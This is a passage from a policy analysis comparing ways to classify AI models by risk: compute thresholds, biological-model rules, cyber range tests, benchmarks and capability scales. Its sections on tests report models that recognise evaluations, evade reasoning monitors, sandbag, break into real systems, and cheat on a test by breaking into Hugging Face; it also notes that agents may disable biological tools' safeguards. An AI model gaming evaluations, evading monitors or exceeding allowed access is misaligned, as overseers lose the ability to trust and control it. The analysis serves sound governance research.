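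Neither set of rules has a compute threshold. A small public chatbot has to go through the process, while a much stronger model used only for a company's own research does not. This makes sense if the main concern is what the public reads. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, although the rules also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination. The approach is less suited to finding models that could help an attacker or escape human control, which are risks listed in version 2.0 of the framework.

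A Chinese national standard sets out what generative AI services should do to be safe. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), gives the standard's starting date as 1 November 2025. In its introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

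China's emphasis on services offered to the public leaves a gap like the one Kang described in South Korea. A bank that uses its own generative model to assess loan applications does not offer that model to the public, so the bank would not normally have to file it. China's Personal Information Protection Law can still protect the applicants, because it requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair.

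### One model, two ways of combining the factors

Suppose a software company sells lenders a tool for assessing loan applicants, and the tool then changes in the ways below. The Chinese column applies the three factors in version 2.0. It shows only whether the grade would tend to rise or fall, because the framework doesn't weight the factors.

| Version | South Korea | China's three factors |
|---|---|---|
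| A small model scores 2,000 applicants a year for a rural credit union, and staff decide | High-impact, if the score influences the decision enough | Sensitive scenario, but low intelligence and small scale: a lower grade |
| The same tool scores 10 million applicants a year for national banks | The same tier as before | Higher, because of the scale |
| A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP replaces the small one and approves loans by itself | High-impact, and also high-performance if it meets the decree's other conditions | Higher again, because of the intelligence |
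| The large model only drafts the credit union's staff newsletter | High-performance, on the same condition, but not high-impact | High intelligence, but a harmless scenario and small scale: a lower grade |

In South Korea, a loan applicant gets the same protection at a credit union as at a national bank, and the software company knows that winning more customers will not change its tier. But the duties cost a small supplier about as much as a large one, whereas the Chinese factors allow lighter precautions for a tool that few people use.

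Weighing the factors together can also give a high grade to a system that narrowly misses both Korean tests. For example, a service might invest money automatically for 15 million people, using a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below South Korea's compute threshold, and it is unclear whether automatic investment is a listed use, so the service might belong to neither tier. In China, its financial purpose, considerable autonomy and large number of users could together justify a high grade.

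The newsletter is a harder case for the Chinese approach. If the model could help someone break into a bank's computers, it could do so wherever it runs, and one malicious employee would be enough. The harmless scenario and small number of users might still lower the grade. South Korea's compute tier avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the customer's purpose. The "highest and strictest" rule in China's draft standard might avoid it too, but only if the assessor thought to include a cyber-attack among the newsletter's risks.

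Open-weight models cause a similar difficulty. An assessor could judge such a model's intelligence but would have to guess the other two factors, because the model has no single scenario and nobody knows how many people will use it. Version 2.0 warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from such models, an answer Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. South Korea's compute threshold is easier to apply to open-weight models, since it does not depend on who downloads them or why.

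## Narrow models with dangerous capabilities in biology

Some AI models do only one kind of task but could help cause serious harm, and governments worry most about those that work on biology. The British diagram of 2023 had a box for such models. Most later laws don't cover them, because those laws apply only to general-purpose models or to models trained with very large amounts of compute. The United States was an exception from October 2023 to January 2025, while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

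### What biological models do

Biological models usually learn from sequences, the strings of letters that represent proteins and DNA, rather than from text as language models do. Some make predictions. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other models estimate how a mutation will change what a protein does. Others produce designs, such as a protein that should bind to a chosen target. The most ambitious models work on whole genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

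Researchers use these models to develop vaccines, drugs and gene therapies. Governments fear them because much of the same knowledge could help an attacker. A model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity helps vaccine designers prepare, but it could also help someone make such a virus. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* warned that people could use biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, also warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens".

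No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, according to Chan and colleagues. They point out that designing a working protein, a whole genome and an organism that spreads among people are separate achievements, and that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. Much of the worry is about future models, as it was with loss of control at the 2023 summit.

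### The threshold of 10^23

Under Executive Order 14110, companies temporarily had to report any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data". The general threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. The order gave no reason for the lower figure, but biological models are much smaller than the leading language models, and probably none of them would have reached the general threshold.

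Evo 2 shows the difference. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its training data came to more than 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA, according to *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), a paper on genetic privacy. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 22 times the biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's 10^25 and about 2% of the 10^26 used in the general part of Biden's order, the three state laws and South Korea's draft decree.

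The word "primarily" left a gap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on scientific text and some biological data. Because most of the data was text, its developer probably would not have had to report it. A much larger model could have fallen into the same gap. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 7 billion known protein sequences, and that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. If the sequences average 200 amino acids, and each amino acid is one token, they would amount to:

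(7 × 10^9) × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

That is 14% of the training data. The model could therefore be trained on every known protein, using more than four times Evo 2's compute, and still be below the only threshold that applied to it.

The order's temporary biological threshold also covered models that its permanent definition of a dual-use foundation model seemed to exclude. That definition required broad training data and usefulness across many contexts, and a model that only designs proteins has neither. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites the threshold as a definition based on the type of training data, which can pick out models that a measure of size would miss.

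The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule four months later.

### How many models exceeded it

Very few biological models exceeded the reporting threshold at first. When Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological sequence models in early 2024, it found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Two Chinese organizations, Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American reporting duty would probably not have applied to them.

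Evo 2 later brought the number to at least two, and no newer count appears to exist. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose ones, but has compute estimates for only a small share of them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, models just below the line would soon have crossed it. But Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), which covers more than 360 models, found that growth had slowed after 2021.

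The larger problem is that compute may be a poor measure of what a biological model can do. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis suggests that the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities useful to an attacker. About a fifth of the models it covers were made by further training existing ones, which usually takes little extra compute. Epoch AI has also found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. A compute threshold would therefore tend to cover the protein language models first, even if a specialised model was more dangerous.

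### The RAND Europe index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025, gives each tool one score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, rather than on compute. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, produced the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced to assess and score.

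RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the two higher grades, which leaves 29 in the lowest:

| Grade | Tools | Share of the 57 | Response |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Lowest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The 23% is a share of the most advanced tools, not of all biological AI. Most of the other 1,074 tools are probably less worrying, though the researchers did not grade them.

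According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight of the 13 highest-risk tools (61.5%) were fully open source. That share partly reflects the scoring, because a tool that anyone can download scores higher for availability. It is more telling that Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between how useful a tool was for misuse and how accessible it was. This suggests that developers were no more careful with the riskier tools.

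Grading models by both capability and availability makes sense for deciding which to deal with first, because few people can misuse a tool that only selected researchers may use. It works less well for legal classification, because publishing a model's parameters could move the model into a higher grade only after it was too late to recall it. Before a model's release, a law would have to assess what the model could do if it became public.

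The index also reflects a single point in time, and most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study. RAND now plans an observatory that would assess new tools as they emerge and give developers a calculator for estimating their own models' risk.

Epoch AI's newer analysis, which does not grade models by danger, found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models it covered and documented risk assessments for 2.5%. Leading general-purpose language models account for over half of the models with safeguards. Only 1.4% of all other models had any.

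Evo 2 is one of the exceptions because its developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Removing dangerous data makes misuse harder, but governments still have to decide how to classify a model that anyone can download and change.

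### General-purpose models and narrow tools

General-purpose models can increasingly do what only narrow biological models could do before, which weakens the case for putting narrow models in a separate class. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude has autonomously designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. In another evaluation, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert on several computer-based tasks, including designing fragments of DNA.

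General-purpose models can also operate the narrow ones. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models could manage initial interactions with such tools. Many of the tools are hard to use without training in both biology and programming, so an agent that runs them could let many more people use them. The study recommended further tests of whether agents can use the tools to produce designs.

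Laboratory work remains harder than design. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of work done entirely on computers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory result may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then and, according to a later analysis, researchers overstate the practical barriers. But the laboratory result suggests that turning a good design into a weapon is still difficult.

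A separate class for narrow models matters less if a general-purpose model can itself design proteins as well as a narrow tool can, because the EU's upper tier or the state laws may already cover the general-purpose model. But if the general-purpose model needs the narrow tool, the tool becomes more dangerous because the model lets more people use it. Rules for the general-purpose model alone would then miss part of the risk.

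The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop frontier models, concludes that testing agents and biological tools separately may not reveal what they can do together. Safeguards built into a biological tool are also unlikely to be enough, it says, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The brief also says that frontier developers cannot monitor biological tools in general. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right, because most of the tools come from universities. Developers can still test their own models with biological tools attached.

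### A separate class or screening of DNA orders

Governments that rely on DNA screening do not have to decide which models are dangerous. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, and many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that checks its orders and customers can refuse a dangerous request whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a scientific paper. Existing law also applies whatever software a person uses. In the United States it is a crime to develop a biological weapon, and the government restricts who may hold certain pathogens.

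Screening has weaknesses. Chan and colleagues explain that conventional screening has largely looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, while AI can produce sequences that look quite different but work in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software detects some of these. Checking suppliers' orders also doesn't cover DNA that some laboratories make on their own machines. Criminal law mostly acts on people the authorities have already identified, by which time it may be too late.

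A separate class would let a government act earlier, by requiring developers to test a model or limit access before releasing it. The main difficulty is defining the class. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for these tools' capability and risk, so a threshold such as 10^23 operations may miss the dangerous ones. The paper also notes that fairly many research groups across many countries make these tools, whereas a handful of companies make the most advanced language models. A university group of five people could not carry out the safety programme that California expects of a company with $500 million in revenue.

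A class based on capability could be small enough to avoid most of that burden. If a government covered only tools comparable to the 13 in the red grade, the great majority of biologists would be unaffected. Somebody would still have to assess new models to find the few that belong in the class. Eight of the 13 are already fully open, so a new law would mainly affect their successors.

Recent proposals combine the two approaches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, presents a framework for managed access in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. Developers would assign biological tools to risk levels, offer different tiers of access and verify that users are legitimate. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND proposed nine measures in August 2026, including protecting biological tools and datasets and disrupting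 access to the materials a weapon would need.

The combination seems better than either measure alone. Screening should probably come first, because it also works against designs from models that are already public or whose developers are in countries without a law. But it would be the last barrier for a model that anyone could download, and a few tools seem dangerous enough to justify an earlier one. Protecting the most dangerous datasets may achieve more than a compute threshold, if Epoch AI is right that data limits these models. It would also make it harder to restore what developers had removed from a model such as Evo 2.

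### Rules since the order's revocation

The 10^23 threshold ended when Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, and none of the schemes covered so far has replaced it. California, New York and Illinois regulate only general-purpose models above 10^26. The EU's model tiers exclude narrow models, and the UK put off deciding what to do about them. Testing under Trump's Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. South Korea's draft threshold is about 45 times Evo 2's training compute. China's risk grades could in principle take account of a biological model's abilities, but they are not binding.

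California's law does more to address general-purpose models, because it requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons. This risk could include a language model operating a biological tool, but the tool's developer would have no duties under the law.

Screening rules in the United States are also incomplete. A 2024 federal framework based on Biden's order required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, described a spring 2026 bill as the first serious bipartisan legislation to make screening mandatory. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and the signatories of an open letter were still asking for mandatory screening in June.

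## How well training compute and capability tests identify dangerous models

Training compute is a doubtful indicator of how dangerous a biological model is. It works better for general-purpose models, which most compute thresholds apply to, though less well than when governments adopted it. Capability tests measure something closer to harm, but some recent models can recognise when they are being tested.

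### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators need a measure they can apply before anybody knows what a model can do. Training compute meets this need because developers can estimate it in advance, so they can protect the model's parameters against theft from the first day of training. Calculating it costs almost nothing. A developer also can't easily cut compute to escape a rule without making its model worse, whereas it could deliberately lower its model's score on a capability test.

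Training compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out the cost of staff and experiments.

Outsiders can check a model's total training compute without learning the developer's secrets, because a cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Both checks have limits. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would often need foreign help, and billing records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

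More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler accept that these links, and the one from capability to risk, are imperfect. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but performance at a particular task can jump or occasionally get worse. Erben and colleagues also find that compute predicts a model's average performance better than it predicts any single ability. Risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself.

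Heim and Koessler therefore want training compute to trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and heavier duties to depend on the test results. They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full assessment only if it does.

### Hooker's objections

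The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, partly because of better data and training techniques. She also found no clear scientific justification for setting the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

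Erben and colleagues concede much of this, but answer that the EU can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold. That is a fair answer for the EU, but officials in California, New York and Illinois have no such power. Erben and colleagues propose setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's figure from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

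Their proposal uses the number to find the most advanced models, which may not be the only dangerous ones. Their report includes an example of how little compute an ability can need. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by training it further on well-chosen artificial examples, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so the result supports Hooker's argument more for narrow abilities than for general ones.

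The dispute is partly about what a threshold is for. Before training, there is no obvious alternative to compute for choosing which models to examine first, but Hooker is right about how poorly it shows whether a model is dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold ages

The UK government's 2023 discussion paper cited research suggesting that the compute needed for a given performance roughly halves each year. A common estimate is faster, a threefold fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If a government fixes a threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the rate holds, the model that only just qualified at the start becomes steadily easier to match:

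| Years since the threshold was fixed | Compute for the same performance | Chips, if it first took 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 |

After three years, a developer can build an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh of the compute and stay far below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. At both rates, performance that cost $70 million would cost, three years later:

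$70 million ÷ (3^3 × 1.3^3) ≈ $1.2 million

Many more organisations can afford that, so a fixed threshold gradually stops sparing only the harmless.

The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results for different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold or more as a possibility.

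The highest figure, about sixtyfold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the least compute used so far to train a model to each level of capability, and it relies on the author's subjective weights for those levels. Its figure may also include reductions from copying larger models, whose training compute isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

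The choice of rate makes a large difference. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. That is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

Progress may also be less steady than a yearly rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute to one design change, from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were much smaller for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. Legal thresholds are about a billion times higher than that, so the small-model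 result is weak evidence that progress is slow for the models they cover. Even if a regulator updated its threshold every year, a sudden advance could make it outdated before the next update.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

More models cross a compute threshold as training budgets grow, even though better methods let some capable models stay below it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models grows fivefold a year.

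The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is not well documented. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models by June 2025, and no newer count appears to exist. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 such models by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. Growth from 30 to 165 at a constant percentage rate would put the total at about 60 at the end of 2026. Only projections appear to be available for models above 10^26, including one from Epoch AI, cited by Maldonado, of roughly 30 notable models by 2027.

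Such forecasts are uncertain. Predictions by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. In June 2025, the count was already more than 30, above the low end of that range.

Even the number of models in the middle forecasts would strain a regulator. The EU would have 165 models in the class, about eight times the maximum of 20 that Erben and colleagues suggest, and the AI Office's safety unit is small. Many of the 165 would be old models, and their training compute doesn't help officials tell which of those are still dangerous.

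### Capability that training compute misses

**Distillation** gives a small "student" model some of the ability of a larger "teacher" at a fraction of the cost, and how large the fraction looks depends on what officials count. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes:

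6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter that a prediction needs, so the text takes:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

If the teacher generates ten drafts of everything and the developer keeps the best, generating the text takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same student's total could therefore be 4.8 × 10^23, 8.5 × 10^24 or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the last is above the EU's threshold. None of these totals includes the compute used to train the teacher.

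Under the AI Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward a model's training total. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute if other models could learn from the same text, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They would count a teacher model's compute if its output were useful only to the student model being trained. Their rule is easier to administer, but it gives the lowest compute total to the kind of model that most needs monitoring.

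**Longer reasoning at the time of use** adds capability that a count of training compute misses. A model can write out a long chain of steps before it answers, or produce many answers and select one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. A model as weak as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in computing, but the paper also reproduces a result in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

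This computation would be awkward to count because the total depends on the customer. A law firm might run the model for two seconds, while a criminal group might run it for two days. Erben and colleagues consider such techniques the responsibility of whoever uses the model, and leave them out of thresholds for developers.

Training compute thresholds cover long reasoning that happens during training, which can be most of the total compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A formula that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the operations. Developers who train reasoning models on the models' own attempts at problems could undercount in the same way, which is a reason to also require an estimate based on the hardware.

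**Added tools**, such as a web browser, change what a model can do without changing the model itself. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. They would set the threshold with such gains in mind, since nobody could recount compute every time a customer connected a new tool.

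Someone can distil a small model, let it reason for hours and also give it hacking software. The training compute total will include, at most, the compute used for distillation.

### The cyber tests of December 2026

A capability test avoids these problems by measuring what the finished model can do with its tools and as much time as the tester allows. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and Zero Energy simulates a company's network. Both OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer, had never succeeded.

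The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders tried to stop the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The result shows what the models could do for someone who had stolen them or bypassed their safeguards and was attacking a company that wasn't watching for intruders. If Sol's attempts lacked the extra access, the comparison also exaggerates the difference between the models. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, a level Sol had not reached.

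Progress had been fast all year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Part of the abruptness may come from how testers score such a task. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model has the same chance of completing each:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
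|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model can improve a lot while its test score stays near zero, then gain most of the available points from a modest further improvement. Heim and Koessler likewise say that apparent jumps in capability can depend on how finely one measures it.

This creates two problems for a government that sets tiers by test score. A boundary set at taking over the network gives almost no warning, because the last model before the jump scores zero, just as a harmless model would. And once a model succeeds every time, the test can't be used to distinguish it from a stronger successor. Officials would do better to record how far each model gets, set the boundary some way before complete success, and have a harder network ready. They would also have to accept that a model might go from the bottom tier to the top in one release, leaving the developer little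 time to prepare for the higher tier's duties.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

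Later models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model knew it was in an evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Models also mistake real environments for simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

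How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether a model *would* do something harmful, a model that recognises the test can behave well, and the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it measures whether a model *can* do something, recognition matters only if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores on ability tests are more trustworthy than low ones, because a model can't take over a well-built test network by pretending. High scores still need checking, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on a test.

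Low scores on capability tests are less trustworthy than high ones, which is a problem for a law that exempts models with low scores. Developers can deliberately lower a score or, as Erben and colleagues point out, submit a version that differs from the one they sell. Even honest testers can miss an ability by phrasing their questions poorly.

### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Most benchmarks measure general ability, while safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour or help with something dangerous. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) found that safety benchmarks were still immature. One survey listed 144 safety datasets, but many cover only a narrow topic, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

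Capability tests for hacking were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money, which may not reveal much about how well it would persuade a person. MLCommons, an industry group, keeps some of the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark private so that developers can't train for them. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models gave unacceptable answers to more than 10% of its prompts.

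Vanschoren's main argument for safety benchmarks is that a model can be dangerous without being very capable overall. A mediocre model might readily help with a cyber-attack, and a general benchmark would not show this. The study therefore proposes a "dual trigger", in which officials consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies. It does not make clear whether a model would have to meet both conditions or only one. If both were required, officials would miss the mediocre but dangerous models that the safety benchmark was meant to identify.

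To limit costs, every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored above a set level of ability, showed warning signs or were meant for a high-risk field would go on to expensive tests in areas such as biological weapons. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but a model with low general ability and undetected hacking ability might never reach the test that would find it. Vanschoren also recommends that human experts try to break the models, since a fixed list of questions can't cover everything, and that officials revise the benchmarks regularly, perhaps every six months.

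### Graded scales of general ability

Some researchers want to replace the single boundary with a scale. The best known is in *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The scale is a grid, with performance on one side and generality on the other. These were its levels and some of its examples in 2023:

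| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None yet |
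| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

The grid resembles the British diagram of the same year, but it rates performance instead of potential harm, which makes it a poor guide to danger. For example, Stockfish, a chess program, is in the same box as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A general model's level also depends on how well it does most tasks, so a model could be rated competent overall and still be an expert hacker.

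The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales and give no overall grade. The scales are: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings, which described AI at the end of 2024, were all at level 2 or 3 and are now badly out of date.

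Separate scales show strengths that an average hides. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch's general capabilities index and in mathematics, but not in software engineering. A government worried about hacking would learn more from the software engineering result than from the index. But the OECD designed its indicators to describe the state of AI for education and employment policy. None of its nine scales measures how much a model can help with weapons or attacks, so officials could use them to judge a model's generality but not its potential harm.

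Other proposals grade more than capability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) is closer to a legal scheme. It would assign each system to the highest of three tiers indicated by its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, or its purpose and safety record. Training compute could raise a system's tier but not lower it, and placement in the top tier would depend mostly on tests for dangerous capabilities. This handles a small, distilled model better than compute alone does, provided someone tests the model.

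### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, the leading developers began to discuss perplexity, a measure that lies between compute and capability tests. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity to define the limits, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed.

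Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four correct tokens in a short phrase, its perplexity would be about 2.8, meaning that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect model would score 1.

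A model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, falls as training compute rises. Compute affects risk through loss and then capability, so perplexity is one step closer to risk than compute is. Perplexity would also reflect gains from a more efficient training method, which a compute threshold misses. Because it changes smoothly, it should give more warning than a test that a model either passes or fails.

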